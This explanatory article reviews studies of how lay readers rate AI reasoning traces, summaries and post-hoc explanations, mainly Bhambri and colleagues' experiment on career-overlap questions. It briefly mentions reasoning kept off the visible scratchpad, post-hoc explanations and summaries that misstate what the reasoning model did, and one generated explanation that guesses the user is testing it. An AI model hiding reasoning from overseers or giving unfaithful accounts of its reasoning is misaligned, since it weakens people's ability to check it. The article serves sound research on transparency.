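# Rating the Readability of AI Reasoning: Predictability, Comprehensibility, Interpretability and Faithfulness as Judged by Lay Users

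## Reasoning traces, lay readers and rating scales

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes between a question and its final answer. Most of it is ordinary prose, so people who can read the answer can usually read the trace too, and many take it for an explanation of how the model reached the answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had lay users, meaning readers with no special training in machine learning or in the subject of the question, rate traces for four properties. Predictability is how well readers feel they can anticipate later steps from earlier ones. Comprehensibility is how well they feel they understood the reasoning and followed each step. Interpretability is how much they feel the trace helped explain why the model answered as it did.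 Faithfulness here means readers' judgement that the trace has no major gaps and agrees with the facts supplied.

### What a trace is for

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every new token depends on the ones before it. A reasoning trace is made of tokens, just as an answer is. *What is reasoning*, a developer's explanation from August 2026, illustrates this with gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. The model writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, followed by its working, and then a marker that opens a "final" channel, followed by the answer. Ordinary software reads the markers and sends the working and the answer to different places.

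Companies train models to write traces because the answers get better. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, explains that a model answering in a single pass has to get everything right at the first attempt. With a trace, the model can restate the question, try an approach, check intermediate results and abandon an approach that fails, and the final answer draws on all of that text. OpenAI gives its developers much the same explanation and says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

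Bhambri and colleagues point out that training on reasoning traces serves mainly to improve performance on a task, and that a trace can do this without being correct or intelligible to a person.

People still read traces as explanations, understandably, because a trace comes before the answer and proceeds towards it in steps. In a post carried in Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalled that when he briefed people on the company's first reasoning model before its release, seeing the trace live was usually the "aha" moment. Companies have also encouraged people to read traces this way. In *Visible extended thinking*, Anthropic gave trust as one reason for displaying Claude's raw thinking, saying that people who could watch it would find the answers easier to understand and check. Lim, Shin and Hong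 (2026) write in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that researchers introduced the various reasoning formats to improve performance, but people now rely on them to judge whether a response is correct and trustworthy.

A full explanation would also have to describe what actually produced the answer. This property is called causal faithfulness, and clear prose does not guarantee it. Some of the model's reasoning may never be written down. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), which compares the trace to a scratchpad, relays a report that Astra can do more of its thinking off the scratchpad than earlier models.

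### Raw trace, summary and later explanation

The "reasoning" shown to a user can be a raw trace, a summary or a post-hoc explanation. A raw trace is the unedited text that the model generated on the way to its answer. A summary is a shorter version of the trace, usually written by a second model. A post-hoc explanation tries to account for an answer its writer already has. Only the raw trace plays any part in producing the answer. A reader who has the trace can check a summary against it. A post-hoc explanation may draw on the trace or ignore it, and may leave out every false start.

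Anthropic's developer guide includes an example in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of Claude's thinking names the Euclidean algorithm, lists three divisions (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, 147 = 7 × 21 + 0) and gives the result, 21. The reply that follows explains the method to the user, opening with a heading and introducing the algorithm as repeatedly dividing and taking remainders. The guide does not show the raw trace behind the summary and the reply.

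The main chat products now normally show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw chain of thought. In the Claude app, as of late 2026, a user can open a "Thinking" section above the reply to read this summary. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* recommends reading it to verify how Claude arrived at its conclusion. Sometimes Anthropic's safety systems flag something in the text, and it breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable. Anthropic is more explicit with developers, telling them that a different model writes the summary and that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. It also tells them that newer models leave the summary out of the response unless the developer asks for it.

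OpenAI has taken a similar approach. When it began to give users a fuller view of its o3-mini model's reasoning in February 2025, it still withheld the complete text, Mezha.Media reported. According to its current developer documentation, which covers the GPT-6.2 models, the raw reasoning tokens stay hidden, but developers can request a summary. Google's developer interface returns only the final output unless developers switch on "thought summaries", which Google describes as synthesized versions of the raw thoughts. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the full thoughts are meant to improve the response, while the summaries give insight into it.

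Few users may read reasoning traces in any case. Google also hides the long thought process in its consumer Gemini app, to keep the display cleaner. When developers protested at the loss of raw thoughts, Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the share of people who read them in the app "is very small", according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Kilpatrick gave no figure and was defending an unpopular decision, but his remark casts doubt on the idea that ordinary users read traces closely.

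Some models with downloadable weights still provide raw traces. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks developers who host those models to return the raw text to the calling program by default, but advises them not to show it to end users. Bhambri and colleagues used DeepSeek R1, whose unedited reasoning they could collect by prompting it. Users of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini therefore seldom see the raw traces that researchers can most easily study as a model's reasoning. Ratings of summaries are closer to daily life, but a high mark for clarity may reflect the model that wrote the summary more than the model that did the reasoning.

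### Asking for an opinion, and setting a test

The rating studies use Likert items, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert. Each item pairs a statement with an ordered row of options. For instance, participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study read "I understood the reasoning followed by the model" and marked a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

These numbers mainly give an order. A 4 expresses more agreement than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2, and two people may mean different things by 4. Many researchers therefore summarise an item by its median, the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted, instead of its mean. To compare two groups, they often use a test that relies only on order, such as the Mann–Whitney U test. The test compares every rating in group A with every rating in group B and counts the pairs in which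 A's rating is higher, with ties counting as half. Two groups of 25 people make 625 pairs. If the groups do not differ, the count should be near 312.5, half the total, and the further it is from there, the harder it is to attribute the difference to chance.

In a between-subjects study, each participant sees only one version of the material, and researchers compare groups of different people. Bhambri and colleagues used this design, with a separate group for each type of trace. In a within-subjects study, every participant sees several versions, usually in shuffled order so that no version always comes first. A between-subjects design keeps participants from marking down a long trace merely because they have just read a short one. However, the groups may judge by different standards. Someone who has seen only rambling traces may give a 4 to one that a reader of tidy traces would rate 2. A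 gap between groups may also come from the people in them, so researchers check that the groups are similar in age and education.

Whatever the design, a Likert item yields a rating, which differs from a performance test. A friend who reads a hollandaise recipe and calls it perfectly clear has rated it. If the friend then makes the sauce successfully, the recipe has passed a performance test. A reader can find the recipe clear and still curdle the sauce, or find it confusing and get the sauce right.

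Readers' reports about reasoning traces can also be paired with tests. Readers may say that they could anticipate the next step or that they followed everything. An experimenter can check the first claim by covering the rest of the trace and asking what comes next, and the second by planting an error and seeing whether they find it. Lim and colleagues collected opinions and set tests in one study, and the formats that participants preferred were not the ones that best helped them find errors.

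Ratings are still useful. People's own reports are about the best evidence of whether they find a text tiring. Ratings cause trouble when someone treats "I understood" as proof of understanding.

### Where lay ratings fit among evaluations

Researchers on explainable AI had to make these distinctions well before anyone was rating chatbot reasoning. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and complained that much of the existing evaluation relied on "you'll know it when you see it." They classified evaluations by who takes part and what those people do.

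Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real people doing the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, or pupils use a program that gives homework hints and then sit an exam. Success is strong evidence because the test measures what the system is meant to do, but experts are expensive and hard to recruit. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations by humans help other people with the same task.

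Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Lay participants can do it, so the pool is larger and the cost lower. It suits general questions about the quality of an explanation, such as which kinds people understand best under time pressure. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. Instead, the researcher measures a formal proxy for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this method is most appropriate once experiments with humans have validated the proxy.

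Lay ratings of reasoning traces are human-grounded evaluations, a category that *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) also associates with non-expert users and simplified tasks. The category includes both opinions and tests, as Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples show. In a binary forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Only the simulation tasks have right answers. An agree–disagree item is closest to the forced choice, which Doshi-Velez and Kim describe as a basic test of face validity, meaning whether something looks right to its intended audience.

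They also ask that a simplified task preserve the essence of the real one. A chatbot user's real task is presumably to decide whether to accept an answer, and filling in a form about the prose is not obviously a simplified version of that decision.

### Why these four properties

Bhambri and colleagues cite Doshi-Velez and Kim among their sources for the four properties, but the field has no standard list. Doshi-Velez and Kim name different aims that interpretability can help to check, including fairness, privacy, robustness and trust. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) condense the literature into faithfulness, stability, comprehensibility and trustworthiness in their survey, *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*. Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations, so a reader could not judge it from one trace. Trustworthiness is the degree to which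 users trust the explanations, and Luo and colleagues warn that users may trust a method that is neither accurate nor faithful.

Properties with the same name may still be defined differently. In the survey, faithfulness concerns the model's decision process, which a reader of the text cannot see. The survey also treats something close to predictability, a person's success in predicting the model's output, as one measure of comprehensibility rather than as a separate property.

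The four properties are therefore a choice, and it is unclear how distinct they are from one another. The questionnaire adds to this uncertainty. Participants read one trace and then rate six statements in a row, which together cover the four properties. A careful reader might follow every step, notice a gap in the argument and rate the statements accordingly. Another might form a single impression, such as "clear" or "a mess", and give all six statements a rating based on it. The ratings may therefore measure four separate properties or only one overall impression.

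## The study that asked for four ratings

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether the reasoning text that is best for training a model is also text that people find readable. They hypothesized that traces that make a model more accurate would not seem more interpretable to users, and that they would take more mental work to read. Bhambri and colleagues reported the results in August 2025. A longer paper, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), describes the same design and reports the same ratings, so the two papers count as one study. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published the final version of the longer paper in July 2026.

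### Questions about overlapping careers

Everything the participants read was about people's careers. The questions came from CoTempQA, a dataset on events that overlap in time. For *Living in the Moment*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) generated the dataset's 4,748 questions from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit. A typical question comes with a list of dated facts about one person and asks what other job or office that person held at the same time as a particular one.

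One question in the study was who else employed the Danish executive Stine Bosse while she worked for TDC. She worked for TDC from 27 September 2004 to 28 February 2006, and for Tryg from 30 September 2002 to 1 February 2011. Two jobs overlap if the later start date is on or before the earlier end date. Here those dates are 27 September 2004 and 28 February 2006, so Tryg is a correct answer. Alka is also correct, because its dates are the same as Tryg's.

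Su and colleagues sort the questions by how the two periods relate. In "equal" questions the periods coincide, in "overlap" questions they share only a part, and in "during" questions one falls entirely within the other. "Mix" questions combine these relations and have several right answers. The Bosse question is a "during" question, a type that makes up about two-thirds of the dataset.

Most people can do this. In a test by Su and colleagues, people who had the facts in front of them scored 92.8 out of 100. It is tedious, though, because a list averages about 14 facts. Some of the facts are plainly false. The list for Thomas Wenski, a Catholic bishop, includes a term as President of Vietnam from 1999 to 2001. Such entries matter for rated faithfulness because participants judged whether the reasoning agreed with the facts supplied.

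### Four texts for the same answer

Each group of participants read one kind of text. Bhambri and colleagues collected the raw R1 traces by prompting DeepSeek R1 with questions from the dataset and keeping the responses that ended in the right answer. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to turn those traces into summaries and post-hoc explanations. The prompt for a summary asked for a clear, concise account in under 100 words. For an explanation, GPT-4o-mini received the question, the trace and R1's answer. The prompt also told GPT-4o-mini that it had answered correctly and should explain its reasoning in detail, so it wrote in the first person about an answer that R1 had produced.

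A program wrote the fourth kind of text, the rule-built trace, by filling in a template. The first sentence gives the type of time relation, such as "during", and the second introduces the fact or facts that contain the answer. Bhambri and colleagues call these "correct traces" because anyone can check both parts against the dataset's labels. A trace can be correct in this sense and still leave out most of the reasoning, because the template has no place for comparing dates, the step that determines the answer.

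### What each group read about Gilbert Collard

The appendix to the ACL version contains the texts for all five questions. One question is which position the French politician Gilbert Collard held while a member of the European Parliament, and the answer is general secretary.

The raw R1 trace takes about 320 words to reach its answer. It opens with "Hmm" and a restatement of the question, then gives the date Collard entered the Parliament, 2 July 2019. It lists three other entries: general secretary of the National Rally party from November 2018 to 2022, member of the same party from 2017 to 2022, and member of another party, Reconquête, from 2022. Both National Rally entries overlap with the seat in Parliament. The trace then switches back and forth on whether party membership counts as a position and whether the singular "which position" calls for a single answer. It rules out a job as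 medical director that ended in 2010, treats entries for an Anglican bishop and a shadow secretary as possible data errors, and ends with general secretary as the answer.

The summary covers the same material in about 80 words. It keeps the dates and the choice of general secretary, and drops the hesitation and the rejected entries. In its last sentence, Collard joins Reconquête after his time in the European Parliament, which is wrong because he still had his seat when he joined. The raw trace is unclear on this point, with a remark that the general secretary role ended "at the same time (2022)", and the summary replaces this with a definite but false statement.

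The post-hoc explanation is about 200 words long, longer than the summary and more orderly than the raw trace. It uses July 2019 as an "anchor point", compares the other entries with it, and excludes party membership on the grounds that "position" implies a formal role. It repeats the mistake about Reconquête.

The rule-built trace has about 40 words. It classifies the relation as "during" and quotes one fact, that Collard was general secretary from 30 November 2018 to 2022. It omits the party membership that took up so much of the raw trace, and also the date Collard entered Parliament. To see why the quoted fact answered the question, readers had to find that date in the list and compare it with his term as general secretary themselves. But the rule-built trace adds nothing of its own. The fact it quotes names no organisation, whereas the three other texts call Collard general secretary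 "of National Rally".

It is not quite certain which model wrote the texts participants read. The appendix prints them under the heading "Trace generated by model after SFT" (supervised fine-tuning, or further training on worked examples). This implies that they came from the small models that Bhambri and colleagues trained to imitate each kind of trace. The body of the paper instead describes R1's own output. That account is more detailed and probably right, but if the heading is accurate, participants rated imitations of R1. The same heading covers a fifth text for each question, a deliberately wrong trace, for which neither paper reports ratings.

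Some of the post-hoc explanations are odd. The one about Bosse reads like preparation for an explanation. It includes a guess that the user may be testing the model's ability to parse timelines, and ends with a plan to keep the explanation "tight but thorough". Another concerns Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau, a nineteenth-century member of Canada's House of Commons. The raw trace, the summary and the rule-built trace all list two simultaneous offices, Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. The explanation rules out the second because nobody can sit in both chambers at once, an argument based on constitutional law rather than the dates. Ratings of these texts are therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to a well-made explanation.

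### How lay the readers were

Bhambri and colleagues recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and assigned 25 to each kind of text. (The introduction to the August 2025 paper gives 125 people in five groups, but the rest of that paper and the ACL version give 100 in four.) Participants earned $12 an hour for a session the researchers expected to last about 15 minutes.

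They were mostly middle-aged or older. In each group, about 35–40% were between 35 and 50, 30–35% were 51 or over, 20–25% were between 26 and 34, and 5–10% were under 26.

The participants were also unusually well educated. In each group, 45–55% had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 20–30% had a master's degree and 10–15% had a doctorate. A small minority had stopped at high school, an associate's degree or some college. Between 30% and 45% of the participants had a postgraduate degree, compared with 14.9% of American adults aged 25 and over, according to CC Daily's *DataPoints* (2025), which draws on Census Bureau figures. The participants' ages do not explain the difference. At least three-quarters of each group had a bachelor's degree or higher, compared with 42.8% of people aged 25 to 39 and 34.2% of those aged 55 and over in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau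 Releases New Educational Attainment Data* (2025).

Bhambri and colleagues use "lay" for people who can easily understand and answer questions such as which of two jobs came first, which takes no special training. The participants may not all have been lay in their knowledge of AI, though, because the paper describes them only by age and education. Some may have worked in computing or used reasoning models every day. It is hard to tell whether their high level of education raised or lowered the ratings, since practised readers may cope better with a long trace but may also notice a gap in it sooner.

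The four groups were similar in age and education, which helps the comparison between texts. But with 25 people in each group, a few harsh or generous raters can shift a group's figures.

### The six statements and their ratings

Participants first read instructions and one example. They then saw five questions, each with a list of facts, the model's answer and a text labeled "Reasoning". The instructions described that text as a step-by-step explanation of how the model arrived at its answer. All four groups read this description, including the group whose texts a program had assembled from a template.

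After each of the five questions, participants rated the six statements on the five-point agree–disagree scale. One statement covers predictability, two comprehensibility, one interpretability and two faithfulness. At the end, participants answered three questions about workload on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

The table gives all the results. It paraphrases the two longest statements and quotes the others. High figures are good in the first six rows and bad in the last three. The papers report the figures as medians, but the decimals make them look more like averages.

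| Property | Statement or question | Rule-built trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Raw R1 trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | From the earlier parts, I could tell what steps or conclusions were coming | 4.82 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 3.48 |
| Comprehensibility | "I understood the reasoning followed by the model" | 4.56 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 3.46 |
| Comprehensibility | "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion" | 4.84 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 3.46 |
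| Interpretability | The reasoning helped me see why the model reached its conclusion | 4.86 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 3.31 |
| Faithfulness | "There were no major gaps or missing reasoning steps in the reasoning" | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 3.33 |
| Faithfulness | "The reasoning is consistent with the facts or evidence provided in the context" | 4.84 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 3.34 |
| Workload: mental demand | "How mentally demanding was the task?" | 2.31 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 4.65 |
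| Workload: effort | "How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?" | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 4.54 |
| Workload: frustration | "How frustrated, stressed, and annoyed were you?" | 2.42 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 4.58 |

Raw R1 traces received the lowest ratings on every statement (3.31 to 3.48), and rule-built traces received the highest (4.56 to 4.86). Bhambri and colleagues compared the two groups using the Mann–Whitney U test with a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests. The groups differed significantly on all four properties. For predictability, the count in favour of the raw traces was 176.5, far below the 312.5 expected if the groups did not differ.

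All six ratings of the raw traces are above 3, the middle of the scale, so on the whole these readers leaned slightly towards agreeing that they understood the trace and could see why the model had answered as it did. The ACL paper's abstract calls the raw traces "least interpretable" relative to the other three kinds of text.

The largest gap in the table is between the raw traces and the other kinds of text. Averaged over the six statements, the ratings are about 3.4 for raw traces, 4.3 for explanations, 4.5 for summaries and 4.8 for rule-built traces. The explanations share the raw traces' chatty first person ("Alright, let me break this down"), so that manner cannot explain why the raw traces were rated nearly a full point lower. Their length and the doubling back seen in the Collard trace are likelier causes. The five raw traces total well over a thousand words, not counting the lists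 of facts, while the five rule-built ones total a few hundred at most. Because the kinds of text differ in length, style and content, the study cannot separate the effects of each.

Two ratings seem surprising given the texts. Readers of rule-built traces gave 4.72 to the statement that the reasoning had no major gaps, although those traces never compare the dates. Perhaps the comparison seemed too obvious to count as a missing step, or readers made it themselves without noticing. The summaries got their lowest rating, 4.24, for agreement with the facts. Slips like the one about Reconquête could explain this, but the papers do not report ratings for each question.

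### Workload

The last three questions come from the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed as a paper questionnaire in the 1980s. Researchers have used it in aircraft cockpits, control rooms and simulators, according to NASA. The full index is a weighted average of six scales (mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration). Bhambri and colleagues used the three that seemed to suit reading and reported each separately.

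The raw traces did much worse on workload than on the six statements. Their workload ratings run from 4.54 to 4.65, close to the top of the scale, and no other text reached 3 on any of the three questions. In the abstract of the ACL version, Bhambri and colleagues report that the raw traces averaged 3.39 for interpretability and 4.59 for workload, so a reader could evidently find a trace exhausting and still partly agree that it made sense.

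The rule-built traces had the lowest mental demand, at 2.31, but the summaries caused less frustration, and both the summaries and the explanations took less effort. This may be because people who read a rule-built trace had to compare the dates themselves. Raw and rule-built traces differed significantly on all three workload questions. Surprisingly, the raw traces' mental demand (4.65) did not differ significantly from that of the summaries (2.87) or the explanations (2.92).

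NASA-TLX is also a set of ratings, and here it covers the whole session, including the lists of facts and the 30 marks on the form. Those parts were the same for everyone, so differences between the groups should still come from the texts. The effort question fits the session badly because it refers to the person's "level of performance", but participants already had the model's answer and nobody scored them.

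### Training models on the same four texts

The other half of the study tested how useful the traces are for training a model. Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned four small models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each training example contained a question with its facts, a trace and the right answer. The researchers trained separate copies of a model on each kind of trace, then compared how well the copies answered new questions. They used 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing.

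Training on raw R1 traces gave the most accurate answers in every model except Qwen3-8B, one of the four tested. The largest gain was in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smallest model. Copies trained on rule-built traces did worse than copies trained on summaries or explanations. In a related experiment on correct and incorrect traces, training on rule-built traces did worse than training with no traces. Qwen3-1.7B got 52.88% of its answers right after training on rule-built traces, and 60.33% after training on questions and answers alone.

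The text readers liked least was usually the best for training, while their favorite was among the worst. The content of the traces may explain this. A raw trace goes through the entries one by one to work out which dates overlap, so a small model trained on raw traces learns to write out those comparisons before it answers. A model trained on the template learns to name a relation and copy a fact, and must get both right without writing out any working. Length could also matter, since a longer trace gives the model more of its own text to draw on. The experiment did not separate the effects of content and length.

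The training sets may also have differed in size, because those based on R1's output contained only questions that R1 had answered correctly, while a program can build a template trace for every question. If the rule-built set was larger, the poor result from training on it is more surprising.

The evidence for a general conflict between usefulness and readability is weaker than the contrast suggests. The study compared only four kinds of text, and the two extremes differ in almost every way other than the question they address. The summaries and explanations show that a text can be fairly readable and still be more useful for training a model than the template. The study didn't test a trace that kept all of R1's date comparisons but cut the back-and-forth.

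### What the authors conclude

Based on these results, Bhambri and colleagues recommended in August 2025 that developers use reasoning traces only to improve a model's performance, without expecting users to find them interpretable, and work separately on explanations meant for users. The ACL version keeps this advice and proposes separate training objectives or modules for user-friendly explanations. It also ends with a call for training methods that better balance performance with human interpretability, which leaves more room for a single text that both improves performance and explains the reasoning to users.

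The results support the first part of the advice reasonably well. A trace can be useful in training even if readers find it a chore to read, so there is little reason to expect that training for accuracy will also produce readable text. The results give weaker support for separate explanations. High ratings show that people were comfortable with the shorter texts, but a comfortable reader may still have a wrong idea of how the model reached its answer. Participants gave the rule-built traces 4.86 for helping them see why the model reached its conclusion, although the paper says those traces came from a program that already had the answer.

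Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose simple questions that lay users could easily understand and answer, and they suggest that later studies hire experts to rate traces on mathematics or coding. They also had limited computing resources and used models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the training result may not hold for larger ones. The ACL version adds that many problems in mathematics and programming have no general method for step-by-step reasoning, which would make it hard to build checkable traces for them.

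The study is also limited by its examples. All 100 participants saw the same five questions, and the raw trace ends in the right answer every time. The ratings therefore don't show how these readers would have judged a trace that led to a wrong answer.

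## Comprehensibility: feeling that one follows and being able to show it

The comprehensibility rating is based on two statements. The first, "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", is about the reasoning as a whole, and the second, "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion", is about its parts. A person can agree with the second but not the first, for example after checking a proof line by line without seeing why it works.

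The same thing can happen with a reasoning trace. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) includes one about Betty, who wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice that, so she still needs $5. The trace reaches this answer early, then repeats the sum, rereads the question and sets up an equation, which gives $5 again. Every line is simple arithmetic, so a reader could follow them all and still wonder why the same numbers keep coming back. Another reader might see at once that the trace solves the problem and then checks it, and skip the checks. That reader has understood the plan but can't honestly say they followed each step.

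In the four-rating study, Bhambri and colleagues found that readers rated both statements almost the same for raw traces, summaries and explanations. Rule-built traces scored 0.28 higher for following each step than for understanding the reasoning. This makes sense, since two short sentences are easy to follow but leave out the plan, which is to compare the dates. But the gap is small for a group of 25 people, and Bhambri and colleagues tested for differences between kinds of text, not between statements. For the other texts, readers may have treated the two statements as the same question.

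### A test with right answers

Bhambri and colleagues took their properties partly from *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023), which measured comprehensibility with multiple-choice questions instead of ratings. The study defined comprehensibility as a user's ability to learn from explanations how features affect a prediction and apply that knowledge to other cases of the same class. It defined predictability as how well an explanation helps users predict the model's output for a new case, including when the model is wrong.

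The model in the study sorted Boston apartments into low, medium and high price using five features, including the number of rooms and the local crime rate. In a trial run, participants read their own ideas about things like crime into the explanations. Jalali and colleagues therefore renamed the features F1 to F5, so that participants had to rely on the explanations alone.

Each participant saw explanations from either LIME or SHAP, two widely used tools. LIME fits a simple model that imitates a complex model around a single case, and shows which features mattered in that case. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Both tools produced charts, so participants had no prose reasoning to follow.

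All 46 participants had technical backgrounds and experience with machine learning or data science, so they were not lay users, although 34 had never used explanation tools of this kind. Twenty-four received LIME and 22 received SHAP. They gained 2 points for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one, and scored 0 for "I do not know".

For the comprehension test, participants studied three explained apartments that the model had classed as low-price. They then answered four questions about each of two new apartments, such as which two features counted most towards a low price. The mean total was 13.73 with SHAP and 11.42 with LIME, a difference that was not significant. SHAP users did much worse on the second apartment (5.55) than on the first (8.18). The model was less sure of its classification of the second apartment, and Jalali and colleagues conclude that SHAP's charts are harder to understand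 when the model is close to a different decision. LIME users scored 5.42 and 6.00, with no significant difference. (A mean above 8 on four questions implies that one carried extra points, probably the one asking for two features.)

The prediction test was harder. Participants saw one explained apartment from each price class, then two new apartments that the model had put in the wrong class. They answered four questions about each new apartment, the last of which was what the model would predict. They could earn up to 4 points on that question for naming both the true class and the model's. Mean total scores were again similar, at 5.64 for SHAP and 6.38 for LIME. Of the 92 answers about the model's prediction, 35 (38%) were right, compared with the third expected from guessing among three classes. Of the 22 SHAP users, 15 gave the apartment's true class but not the model's mistaken one.

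Participants then answered the same questions about the same apartments again, but the explained examples now included some of the model's mistakes, as well as counterfactual cases, which show what would have led to a different class. Correct predictions rose to 54 of 92. LIME users improved significantly in every analysis, but SHAP users did so only after a statistical adjustment for differences between individuals. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because no group repeated the questions without the new examples.

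### When a task feels easier than it is

Partway through the study, Jalali and colleagues began asking participants which of the two comprehension tasks was harder. Of the 20 people asked, 15 said the one about the first apartment. One explained that they hadn't known how to use the charts at first but did by the second apartment. Yet none of the 15 answered the questions about the second apartment correctly. Jalali and colleagues call this a mismatch between perceived and actual comprehensibility.

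The finding needs some care because everyone did the apartments in the same order, so practice would make the second feel easier regardless of what people understood. "Correctly" presumably means getting all the questions right, since the average score on the second apartment was well above zero. Calling one task harder is also not the same as claiming to have understood the other. Still, participants had become more comfortable with the charts without mastering them, and an agree–disagree item would have recorded that comfort.

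Confidence was an unreliable guide in other ways. The confidence that participants reported at the end matched comprehension scores among SHAP users but not among LIME users, whose median score was 14 for people with average confidence, 10 for the most confident and 11 for the least. Some people also underrated themselves. Eight SHAP users said that the charts had confused them very much, even though their predictions had improved. One could not have told from the self-reports alone that they tracked performance with only one of the two kinds of chart.

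### What changed when the test became a rating

Jalali and colleagues asked participants to apply an explanation to an apartment they had seen no explanation for, but Bhambri and colleagues gave participants no new case to work on. Their data therefore would not show whether a reader who gave a trace a 5 had misunderstood it.

The rating also lacks the earlier safeguard against prior knowledge. Hiding the feature names forced people to rely on the charts. With the career questions, participants could work out the answer from the facts and then credit the trace with making it clear.

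Ratings also have advantages over comprehension tests. Multiple-choice questions suit a chart of five features, but it is harder to define what counts as understanding a raw trace that changes direction several times. The same two rating statements work for any text, and lay users can respond to them without training. Jalali and colleagues needed a training phase and about an hour per person, whereas Bhambri and colleagues planned for 15 minutes. A rating can also pick up confusion that a reader eventually overcomes, which a test would miss.

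Researchers can measure both the feeling of following and the ability to show it. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants rated an algorithm's understandability and four other qualities on a seven-point scale. They then took tests with right answers on understandability and two of those qualities. The researchers collected the ratings first so that the tests would not influence them, which is sensible because people soon realize what they have missed when they face a hard question. A trace study could do something similar with little extra work. After the trace about Gilbert Collard, for example, researchers could ask participants to explain why his party membership was not the answer.

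### Why long traces lose their readers

Luo and colleagues list size, meaning how much a user has to process, among the general ways to assess an explanation. Size is an obvious problem for raw traces, and their order can be just as big a problem.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models online. Each read a trace that contained errors and tried to understand it and find what had gone wrong and why. Three complained that the trace was too long or had no summary. Four couldn't follow how premises led to conclusions, because the text corrected itself, branched, and revised earlier steps. One of those four also complained of abrupt jumps to text that was only loosely connected to what came before. Nine people and a single example are limited evidence, but these were researchers, engineers and students who rated their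 familiarity with such models at 6.7 out of 7 on average, so lay users would probably not find the trace easier to follow.

Not all of the experienced users read from top to bottom. Some began with the plan, others looked for the key assumptions and results, and one checked for repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty. Such readers may understand a trace quite well but still give a low rating to "I could follow each step".

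Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, a tool that draws lines between each step and the steps it depends on, and interviewed 16 people who tried it. Two of the traces in those sessions show why reasoning is hard to follow in plain text. One is a 97-step trace for an arithmetic problem. At one point the model borrows from the thousands digit without reducing it. Later, it repeatedly gets 10 for a single digit, which is impossible, and goes back to change earlier digits. A person reading straight through has to remember which of several versions of the digits is current, and the borrowing error that caused the revisions is many lines above.

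The other trace, from DeepSeek R1, answers a question about the New York Yankees' 1977 season. It introduces some statistics with phrases like "but I'm not sure", and later restates them as fact with no new evidence. Each sentence is clear by itself, but readers can notice this change only if they still remember the doubt when they reach the later step.

Participants gave ReasonDiag's more detailed view an average of 6.13 out of 7 for helping them understand the reasoning at a local level. This score is also self-reported, and the study had no comparison group reading plain text. ReasonDiag draws the links between steps, but one participant said that once many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps were connected.

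### Asking readers for the plan

Felder and colleagues tested comprehension of long traces more directly. They recruited 18 people through a university mailing list, 11 from computer science and engineering and the rest from the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences. Each person read three DeepSeek R1 traces, one as raw text and two in interactive displays that used either expandable blocks or a timeline. For the displays, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had divided the traces into phases and summarised each phase.

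The traces contained a lot of checking. One trace calculated how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and 65.3% of its steps verified and refined the answer. For a question about the number of years between two medieval events, the share was 88.3%.

Participants described the model's main strategy in their own words, and two researchers graded the descriptions as insufficient (0), partial (1) or complete (2) without knowing which display each participant had used. Participants also had to find the step at which the model became confident, say how it checked its work, estimate how much of the trace was checking, and point out any redundant steps.

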